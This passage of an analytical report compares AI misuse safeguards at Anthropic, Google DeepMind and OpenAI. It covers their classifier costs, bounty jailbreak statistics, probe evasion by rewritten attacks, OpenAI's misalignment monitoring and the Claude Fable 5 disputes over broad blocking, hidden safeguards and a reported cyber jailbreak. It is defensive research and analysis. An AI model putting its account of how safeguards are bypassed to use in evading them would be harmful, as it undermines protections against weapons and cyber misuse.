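On this scale, a score of 0 means a 50% probability of harm, and higher scores mean a higher probability. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2, or 88%, and the classifier gives it −3, or about 5%. The final score is −0.25, or 44%. A system that blocks anything above 50% would let the answer continue. If the classifier had given −1 instead, the final score would be 0.65, or 66%, and the system would block the answer.

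The probe's score stays in the final decision because it complements the classifier's. On jailbreak attempts, the two scores were less correlated than the scores of two text classifiers. The exact weights probably don't matter much, since weighting the scores equally was close to the best option in the researchers' tests.

### What the four systems cost and how much they blocked

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives these results for the four systems, with computing costs relative to the older pair of classifiers:

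| System | Relative computing cost | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Anthropic tested the production system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of requests, so more than 99% of the escalated traffic passed the final check.

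The savings are consistent with the cascade formula. If screening takes almost no compute and 5.5% of traffic is escalated, the system uses about 0.055 units per request, roughly an eighth of the two-stage cascade's 0.43. Anthropic estimates that the production system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The percentage would presumably be higher for a smaller main model, because the classifier would need the same compute while the main model needed less.

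The refusal figures are harder to interpret. The table gives 0.073% for the older pair, far below the 0.38 percentage points that had limited the original system's deployment. Sharma and colleagues measured the higher figure for their original classifiers. The lower one comes from Anthropic's later reimplementation of the same design, during its first week in production. The researchers had set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They don't explain the gap, but a different threshold, retrained classifiers and different traffic could all have contributed.

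The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but from a baseline of 0.073%, the drop is only about 32%. The production system also refused about 39% more requests than the two-stage cascade, so the last round of changes made the safeguard much cheaper to run but probably not more accurate on harmless requests. Even so, its 0.05% refusal rate matches the narrow classifier's in the worked example and is far easier to accept than 0.38%.

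Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% figure as a refusal rate on harmless queries during a month of deployment. In the paper, it is the share of all queries that the system flagged in shadow deployment. Attacks are too rare for the two rates to differ much, but flagged queries weren't refused, so the test couldn't show how users would react to refusals.

### How much the attack results prove

Anthropic used a bounty programme to test whether the systems had become more robust. The programme gave participants eight questions related to weapons and offered up to $35,000 for a jailbreak, depending on the campaign. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

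The production system had the lowest failure rate, but all four rates are based on very small counts. The intervals below assume that attempts were independent.

| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
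| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals overlap. If the production system were no more robust than the older pair, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 15% of the time. If it were no more robust than the cascade, that figure would be about half. One more successful attack on the production system would have doubled its measured failure rate, making it higher than the cascade's.

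There is better evidence that the newer designs as a group improved on the older pair. They had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in favour of the newer designs would occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. This comparison slightly overstates the evidence because it groups the systems after the results were known.

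The table understates the uncertainty. Attempts weren't independent, since one person might send thousands of variations on the same idea. The classifiers also protected different main models, though the researchers think this made little difference. For the two-stage cascade and the production system, Anthropic replaced half the questions, raised the maximum reward and gave testers sample questions with their grading criteria. These changes probably made the testers more effective, so the newer systems' failure rates may make them look worse than they are.

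*Constitutional Classifiers++* also reports that the production system's only serious failure took 30 hours to find, longer than the fastest successful attack on any other system. This is weak evidence that the production system is harder to break, because a system with more recorded failures is more likely to have a quick one among them. The cascade's five failures took an average of 33 hours to find.

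No participant found a jailbreak for the production system that answered all eight questions in enough detail, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of work. Participants found none for the two-stage cascade either, but a footnote reports that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The researchers don't report a comparable expert attack on the production system, so the absence of a universal jailbreak for that system may reflect who tested it.

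The classifiers also have to be running. Anthropic's researchers found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when the classifiers worked. Drawing on Anthropic's own Risk Report, Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the biological classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Refusal rates and red-teaming would not reveal this kind of failure, because both measure systems with the classifiers on, so a deployer also has to check which traffic its safeguard covers.

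### Google DeepMind's probes and the problem of long inputs

In January 2026, Google DeepMind published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), which describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini can accept about a million tokens at once, so a prompt might include several entire code repositories.

Probes trained on short prompts often failed on these long inputs. A linear probe that averaged its scores across the whole prompt missed 99% of long attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%.

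The harmful part of a long prompt can be so small that it barely changes the average score across tokens. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 20 make up a harmful request and score 10 each, while the rest score −1 each. The average is −0.9998, compared with −1 without the harmful request.

Using only the highest score avoids this dilution, but every harmless token is then another chance for a false alarm. One probe based on the highest scores caught every long attack in the test but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that averages scores over windows of 10 tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

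An alternative, training an attention probe on long prompts, worked about as well but cost 22 times as much because the activations for so many tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. The extra cost would make it harder to retrain probes often or to test many designs.

### Why false positives got the heaviest weight

Kramár and colleagues chose a probe's threshold by minimising a weighted combination of its error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary requests and a weight of 5 to missed attacks. In the overall test score, they gave a weight of 2 to false positives on harmless cybersecurity requests that resemble attacks.

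The weights treat a missed attack as far worse than a false positive, even though the false positive rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate. This is because the weights apply to rates, and harmless requests are far more common than attacks. In the worked example, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point blocks another 100,000 harmless requests a day, while raising the miss rate by ten points lets through one more attack a day. The weights treat these changes as equally bad, so they imply that one missed attack is as bad as 100,000 false positives.

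The remaining false positives mostly affect people who work in security. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary requests, but 6.7% of short harmless cybersecurity requests and 11.5% of harmless cybersecurity conversations with several turns. Kramár and colleagues consider occasional errors like these acceptable. The test requests were deliberately difficult, so the rates for real security staff are probably lower. A deployer that sells to security staff might still want to give these errors more weight.

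### Calling a language model only when the probe is unsure

Google DeepMind's cascade has two thresholds. It allows a request if the probe's score is very low, treats it as an attack if the score is very high, and uses a language model to classify anything in between. Anthropic's system always runs its larger classifier before it blocks an answer, so Google DeepMind's design saves some computing but relies more on the probe.

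A cascade of this kind had a lower error score than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing, this suggests that the cascade sent roughly 2% of requests to Flash. Sending about 8% produced the lowest error score. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence that the cascade saves money is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

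Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. They give no production refusal rate, so their test results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.05%.

Kramár and colleagues' probes remain weak against attackers who change their approach. The selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks using publicly known jailbreaks, but 42% of those a language model had rewritten to avoid detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of the rewritten attacks, so the problem isn't limited to probes. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite research arguing that doing so may be impossible. They suggest combining probes with measures aimed at users, such as account monitoring.

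### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI added activation classifiers, its version of activation probes, when it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. They screen for harmful biological, chemical and cyber content while the two larger models in the family, Sol and Terra, generate answers. An alarm only pauses the answer for a second check, so a false alarm that the check corrects delays the answer but doesn't block it.

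OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also describes a cascade like Astra's. The first stage screens every conversation by topic, using both activation classifiers and older text classifiers. The second stage is a safety reasoner, a language model trained to apply OpenAI's policies. Screening by topic makes an attack less likely to pass just because it looks like a student's question. But it also sends more harmless conversations to the safety reasoner, which takes more compute to run, especially if many users are biologists or security staff.

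The whole cascade caught 94.8% of harmful biology cases and 80.6% of harmful cyber cases in tests on difficult examples. OpenAI doesn't give a false positive rate or running cost with these figures, so readers can't tell whether the system is more accurate or just stricter. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and admits that this can get in the way of harmless users.

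OpenAI tested its defences against the strongest universal jailbreak its automated search had found. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83% of the tasks in CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skills. The original safeguards reduced this to 10%, and further changes to 0%. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed that weakness, but AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the safety reasoner's written reasoning and the classifiers' decisions, which real attackers can't. AISI expects more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

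OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to monitor its models for misaligned behaviour. This monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. According to Help Net Security, the classifiers check every token and send possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

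The investigators presumably account for most of the 20%, since probes use so little compute. If an investigation took ten times as much compute as the work it examined, investigating only 2% of the work would add 20% to the total. A safeguard can therefore use a lot of compute even if it starts with a probe that uses little. OpenAI later began monitoring for misalignment whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

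### Comparing the three companies' designs

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks | Biological, chemical and cyber harms |
| Text covered | Prompts and answers | Prompts | Prompts and answers |
| Response to a high probe score | Larger classifier, then a combined score | Treats the request as an attack | Pause and a separate check |
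| Share sent to a larger model | 5.5% | About 8% for the lowest error | Not given |
| Running cost | About 1% of the cost of Claude Opus 4 | About one-fiftieth of using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier | Not given for misuse |
| False positives | At most 0.05% of production traffic | 0.7% of short ordinary test requests | Not given |

Anthropic provides the strongest evidence that its safeguard is practical, because it measured both cost and refusals on real traffic. The other companies' safeguards may be just as practical, but outsiders can't tell. The published costs aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's 1% is relative to the cost of running the main model, while Google DeepMind's one-fiftieth is relative to the cost of running another classifier.

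Cyber misuse also seems harder to catch than biological misuse. OpenAI's monitors caught a smaller share of harmful cyber cases, and Kramár and colleagues say that attacks closely resemble legitimate security work and even ordinary programming. A company that applied Anthropic's design to cybersecurity would probably miss more attacks if it still blocked only 0.05% of requests.

Adapting a classifier to a new harm can introduce new errors. Google DeepMind can give its language model classifier a new task by changing the prompt. Anthropic trains a specialised classifier, which can be more robust but may learn a different rule from the one its developers intended. Martin and Roger (2026) studied this with open models in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*. Training a model to recognise cyber harm also made it better at spotting dangerous actions by AI agents,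 by 75% as much as training directly on that task would have. But the trained model also began to flag chemical harms and misinformation when instructed to look only for cyberattacks.

Martin and Roger largely corrected this by then training the model to follow general instructions, which slightly lowered its accuracy on cyber harm. A deployer that retrains a classifier should test it on neighbouring subjects as well as the intended one. Otherwise, a cyber classifier could start blocking chemistry students unnoticed while its results on cyberattacks kept improving.

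## Choosing how broadly to block, with Claude Fable 5 as the case

A classifier scores each request, and the deployer decides how high the score must be before the system blocks the request. Anthropic has published a lot about how it made this choice for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. At launch, Anthropic knowingly blocked a large amount of harmless work. Over the next two months it widened some safeguards and narrowed others, as AI researchers, the US government and ordinary users objected to different parts.

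### What moving the boundary does

A diagram in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) arranges requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. A classifier with no safety margin would start blocking at the ambiguous requests in the middle, such as finding vulnerabilities in code. Anthropic deliberately starts blocking earlier, among requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It made the safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

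An invented example shows the effect of a larger margin. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the scores of harmful requests follow a bell curve centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. As in the earlier example, the product receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are harmful.

| Block scores above | Harmless requests blocked per day | Harmful requests missed per day | Extra harmless blocks per extra harmful request caught |
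|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13,500 | 1.6 | |
| 2.5 | 62,100 | 0.67 | 53,000 |
| 2 | 227,500 | 0.23 | 375,000 |
| 1.5 | 668,000 | 0.06 | 2.7 million |

Each time the margin is widened, it blocks more additional harmless requests and catches fewer additional attacks than the time before. If a false positive costs 10 cents, moving the boundary from 3 to 2.5 makes sense when a missed attack does more than about $5,300 of harm, but that threshold rises to about $270,000 for moving it from 2 to 1.5.

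The best place for the boundary is where these costs balance. A deployer should block a request if:

chance it is harmful × harm of a missed request > chance it is harmless × cost of a false positive

If a false positive costs 10 cents and a missed harmful request causes $10,000 of harm, the deployer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. Even a request that is 99.99% likely to be harmless is then worth blocking. Fallback lowers the cost of false positives, which strengthens the case for blocking broadly.

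A margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker disguises harmful requests well enough to lower their scores by 1. The share that gets through rises from 16% to 50% with the boundary at 3, but only from 2% to 16% with the boundary at 2. Anthropic similarly expects many jailbreaks of its own classifiers to get past the outer edge of the blocked region without reaching the dangerous behaviour further in.

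Retraining the classifier can reduce both error rates at once, which moving the boundary can't do. If a better classifier raised the average score of harmful requests from 4 to 5, a boundary at 3 would still block 13,500 harmless requests a day but would miss 0.23 harmful ones instead of 1.6. A wide margin therefore partly makes up for not having a better classifier yet.

### What Anthropic blocked at launch

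Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because it was worried about well-resourced attackers doing risky biological research and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. It therefore sent "most" biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. In August it described the launch setting as blocking "almost all" biology queries.

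Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models includes some of the evidence behind this decision. In one exercise, six biologists with PhDs each teamed up with a specialist in language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease with the help of Mythos 5. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

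The exercise suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise, which is what Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is about. But only six teams took part, and all of them used the model, so graders had to estimate how they would have done without AI. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but acknowledged that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The broad biology block was therefore a precaution against a capability that Anthropic thought the model probably lacked.

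In cybersecurity, Anthropic had better evidence of what the wide margin achieved. An automated attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 5% for Fable 5. AISI found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get Fable 5 to take several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to finish a long one. AISI's results were interim and came from a short test, and it warned against using them to compare Fable 5 with other models.

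Anthropic says that without a very broad biology classifier, it would have had to hold the model back for weeks or months while it built a more precise one. It says it similarly accepted frustrating false positives from the cyber margin so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. It had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch, so it had not simply chosen the cheapest option.

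### How much legitimate work the launch settings interrupted

Based on its own early data, Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Customers can count the fallbacks in their own sessions, because each one produces a notice, but only Anthropic can calculate the rate for all users.

The average could stay below 5% even if nearly every session about biology triggered a fallback, as long as such sessions were rare. In a per-session rate, a session with one interrupted question also counts the same as one in which every question went to Opus 4.8.

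In Anthropic's coding tests, the burden of the safeguards varied by task. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses problems from real software projects, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so the safeguards made almost no difference. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a command-line environment, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a fallback. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The safeguards appear to have removed about 70% of Mythos 5's advantage over Opus 4.8, although the gaps are small enough that chance may explain some of this.

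Anthropic didn't report a Fable 5 score on ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can rebuild a program after seeing only the compiled version and its documentation. Anthropic's cyber classifiers block this kind of task. Attackers take compiled programs apart, but so do engineers who maintain old software whose source code is lost.

A conventional over-refusal test would have missed most of these interruptions. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of Anthropic's sensitive but harmless test questions through the API. Those questions covered the company's general usage policy, so few may have been about advanced biology or hacking, and an answer from Opus 4.8 presumably didn't count as a refusal. A deployer that uses fallback should therefore measure how often users get no answer, how often they get a substitute answer, and how much worse the substitute answers are.

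Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says it uses the data only for safety, to investigate new attacks and reduce false positives. The records help staff find what the classifier wrongly blocks, but customers lose some privacy, even if the classifier never flags them.

### The hidden safeguards on AI development

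The original system card described another safeguard, invisible to users, that reduced Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the passage the day after launch. The safeguard's methods included changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal states and altering its behaviour with a small amount of extra training. Fable 5 would still answer the request, without a fallback or a notice. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

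Press reports and critics differed about which requests the safeguard covered. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) described it as a limit on using the model for AI research. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that it would weaken AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The system card describes a narrower target, giving as examples systems for a model's initial training, infrastructure for training across many computers, and AI chip design. Anthropic expected no effect on the vast majority of AI development or research. An AI project on Alzheimer's would normally fall outside that scope, though the separate biology classifier might well have blocked it.

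Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because Fable 5 could help other developers build dangerous models without adequate safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how serious this risk was. The restriction also protected Anthropic from competitors, and Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. He argued that the frontier would advance anyway and that power would become more concentrated.

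Other critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. Goldman notes that people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety joined the criticism.

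Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. It apologised and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology did. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one to find its boundary. Making a visible safeguard robust enough to withstand this takes time, whereas Anthropic could aim an invisible one more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives. The company called its choice to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version.

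Hiding a safeguard makes it harder to evade, because an attacker who sees a notice for every blocked request can keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. But hiding it also makes each false positive much more harmful. An engineer who could have switched models or complained after seeing a notice might instead spend days building on a deliberately weakened answer. The deployer also loses the complaints that would have shown where its classifier was wrong.

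The harm extends beyond the 0.03% of traffic. Once users know that the model sometimes gives deliberately worse answers, they can't tell whether a bad answer on a related subject is sabotage or an ordinary mistake. Outside researchers who compare models can no longer trust their results in that area either. A deployer can reasonably keep secret how its detection works, but it should tell users when it has intervened in their request. Making a safeguard visible doesn't settle whether the deployer should block those requests at all. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of restrictions.

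### The Amazon report and the export controls

The next dispute was about a request that Fable 5 should have blocked but didn't. On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

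The government acted after a warning from Amazon. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials that the company's researchers had used a series of prompts to make Fable 5 produce information useful for cyberattacks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent the order, citing national security. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and officials had asked Amodei to fix it or remove the model. "Dario refused," Sacks said. He thought calling the jailbreak minor was inconsistent with Anthropic's identity as a safety company.

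Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

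Both sides had interests beyond the technical question. Amazon had committed $13 billion to Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so it was unlikely to raise a false alarm to hurt the company, though it also competes with Anthropic. The government had been in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, and the Pentagon had named the company a supply chain risk in March, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. Anthropic was preparing to go public and had an interest in describing the jailbreak as minor.

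Anthropic published more detail on 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including its small and much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

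If these tests were sound, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Sacks still had a point, because Anthropic's categories treat exploit development as high-risk and its classifiers are supposed to block it. The safeguard failed, but the failure seems to have added little danger. Officials who heard only that someone had bypassed the safeguards on the world's strongest hacking model could not easily tell how little the bypass mattered.

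The wide margin probably contributed to the confusion. When a deployer blocks many harmless requests, any trick that gets one through looks like a jailbreak. A wider margin therefore makes dangerous jailbreaks rarer but can make trivial ones more common. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this one, the same standard would stop essentially all new frontier releases.

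Anthropic trained another classifier anyway. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more. It said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

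The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Users had lost the model for almost three weeks, and Anthropic had blocked more legitimate programming to stop a technique it believed was not dangerous. This was probably a sensible concession to restore access for everyone else, but Anthropic made it for political reasons, and it did little to reduce the risk of an attack.

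### A score for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic's proposed solution was a shared way to rate jailbreaks, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security staff use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

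1. **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
2. **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
3. **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

Anthropic published a fuller draft after Fable 5 returned. The four scores add up to an overall level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the final level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it for a jailbreak that has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique rarely works.

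A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. If Anthropic's tests were right, this would apply to the Amazon finding. If they were wrong and even one of the vulnerabilities was beyond other models, the capability gain would be above zero and the other three criteria would also count. Under this system, the June dispute would have depended on whether other available models could do the same thing, which both sides could test.

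The rating also depends on when someone makes it. In Anthropic's example, a user jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. Before anyone knew about the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner can already detect Log4Shell.

Using a moving baseline is reasonable for judging what one jailbreak adds, but the score would be close to zero if several companies' models were equally dangerous. The draft is therefore much more useful for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak than for deciding whether the models are safe enough to offer. It also leaves out harmless requests, so a developer could respond to every moderate score by blocking more harmless requests.

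Anthropic has said that for the most severe jailbreaks it will start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It also opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the programme because researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity, so it wouldn't help someone who found a way past the biology safeguards.

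### The August revision of the biology safeguards

Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards in early August, about two months after launch. Staff first revised the classifier's constitution, its written list of rules, to add detailed exceptions for harmless uses. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, generated new training data from the revised list and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

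In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 became available for everyday health questions, such as understanding symptoms or laboratory results, and for biology education and more clinical work. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said this left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. It planned to offer those users verified access, which it has since begun to offer life scientists for some of its other models.

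The reduction shows roughly how large the original margin was. If people kept asking the same kinds of questions, about 17 of every 20 biology fallbacks at launch were for requests that Anthropic later decided to allow. The rest weren't necessarily harmful either, since they included ordinary professional research.

The 85% figure shows only one side of the tradeoff, because Anthropic didn't publish how many harmful requests the old and new classifiers missed. Its diagram shows the boundary moving towards the harmful end, while its text describes a classifier that better distinguishes similar requests. Both changes would reduce fallbacks, but only the second can do so without letting more harmful requests through. To show that the revision was an improvement, Anthropic would have to run both classifiers on the same set of attacks and publish the results.

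### The case for blocking broadly first

The best argument for Anthropic's approach is that almost nobody was worse off than if it had delayed the model. Biologists whose questions went to Opus 4.8 got the same answers they would have got during a delay, while programmers, lawyers and financial analysts could use Fable 5 two months earlier, apart from the weeks of the suspension. The August revision also suggests that Anthropic's estimate of the delay was honest, since the narrower classifier did take about two months to build.

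Blocking too much is also easier to undo than blocking too little. Because the model was in use, staff could study real requests while they revised the rules. A company that delayed release until its classifier was precise would have to guess what users would ask.

This argument holds only if delay was the real alternative. Anthropic chose the launch date, and Goldman notes that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. Anthropic could have started work sooner on a more precise biology classifier, or assigned more staff to it. If a company compares a broad block only with the delay that its own schedule made necessary, the block will almost always look good.

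### The case against it

Broad blocking burdens people who did nothing wrong and had no part in the decision. With Fable 5, these included people who might have had the most to gain. Anthropic says that biology and medicine are AI's greatest opportunity to do good, but Fable 5 was least useful to professional biologists. Biologists could at least see what had happened and use another model. Patients who might benefit from faster research would not know that a classifier had slowed it down.

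The larger worry is that temporary restrictions become permanent. A safeguards team that narrows a block takes a small risk of contributing to a disaster, while the benefits go mostly to users it will never meet. Unless someone complains loudly, the team will usually feel safer leaving the block as it is. Fallback can make this worse, because users are less likely to complain about a mediocre answer than about no answer.

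The speed of Anthropic's changes partly fits this worry. Anthropic reversed the hidden safeguards in about two days, after prominent researchers publicly attacked them. It strengthened the cyber classifier within three weeks, while a government order kept the model offline. Biology users, who had less power, waited two months, and professional researchers were still blocked after that. But the changes also differed in difficulty, since showing a notice is easier than training a classifier to distinguish medicine from weapons research. Anthropic had also promised at launch to narrow the biology safeguards, and it has a commercial reason to keep that promise because drug companies are valuable customers.

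Broad blocking was easiest to defend for biology at launch, because the possible harm was catastrophic, Anthropic had some evidence that the model could contribute to it, and no precise classifier was ready. Blocking additional routine coding in response to the Amazon report was harder to defend, because Anthropic had found in its own tests that the reported technique added nothing to what attackers could already do.

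### When to start broad and when to narrow

A deployer can reasonably start with a broad block if the harm would be severe and hard to reverse and tests suggest the new model could add to it. The block should be a substitute for delaying the release, and the fallback model should give blocked users roughly what they had before. Users need to see when the block affects them. The deployer should set a date for reviewing the block and say who is responsible for narrowing it. Anthropic met most of these conditions for biology, but at launch it promised only to narrow the safeguards "as soon as possible".

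By the review date, the deployer should have collected evidence that could change the boundary.

| Evidence | How to get it | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked requests on a topic could not contribute much to the harm | Experts review the topic and a sample of requests | Allow the topic in the written rules and retrain |
| Other available models give the same help | Run the blocked requests on those models | Narrow the block, unless all of the models are too dangerous |
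| A new classifier catches as many attacks with fewer false positives | Red-team both and run the new one in shadow deployment | Replace the old one |
| One profession loses much of its work | Measure fallbacks by type of work | Offer verified access or set a separate boundary |
| A jailbreak gives attackers a dangerous new ability | Red-teaming and outside reports | Block more around that ability and set another review date |

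Counting harmless requests is rarely enough to justify narrowing a block against a catastrophe. In the example at the start of this section, the deployer should block anything with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. To establish with 95% confidence that a topic is below that level, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 blocked requests, or more for a worse harm, without finding a harmful one.

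The deployer therefore has to consider what an answer could help someone do. Many innocent questions about laboratory results don't prove that the next one is innocent, but explaining a patient's cholesterol level can't help anyone make a virus. Anthropic seems to have reasoned roughly this way in August, when it asked experts which uses to allow and wrote the exceptions into its rules. The method works less well for virology, where the same laboratory technique can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and the answer alone doesn't show which one the user wants.

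## Safer answers and verified access as alternatives to refusal

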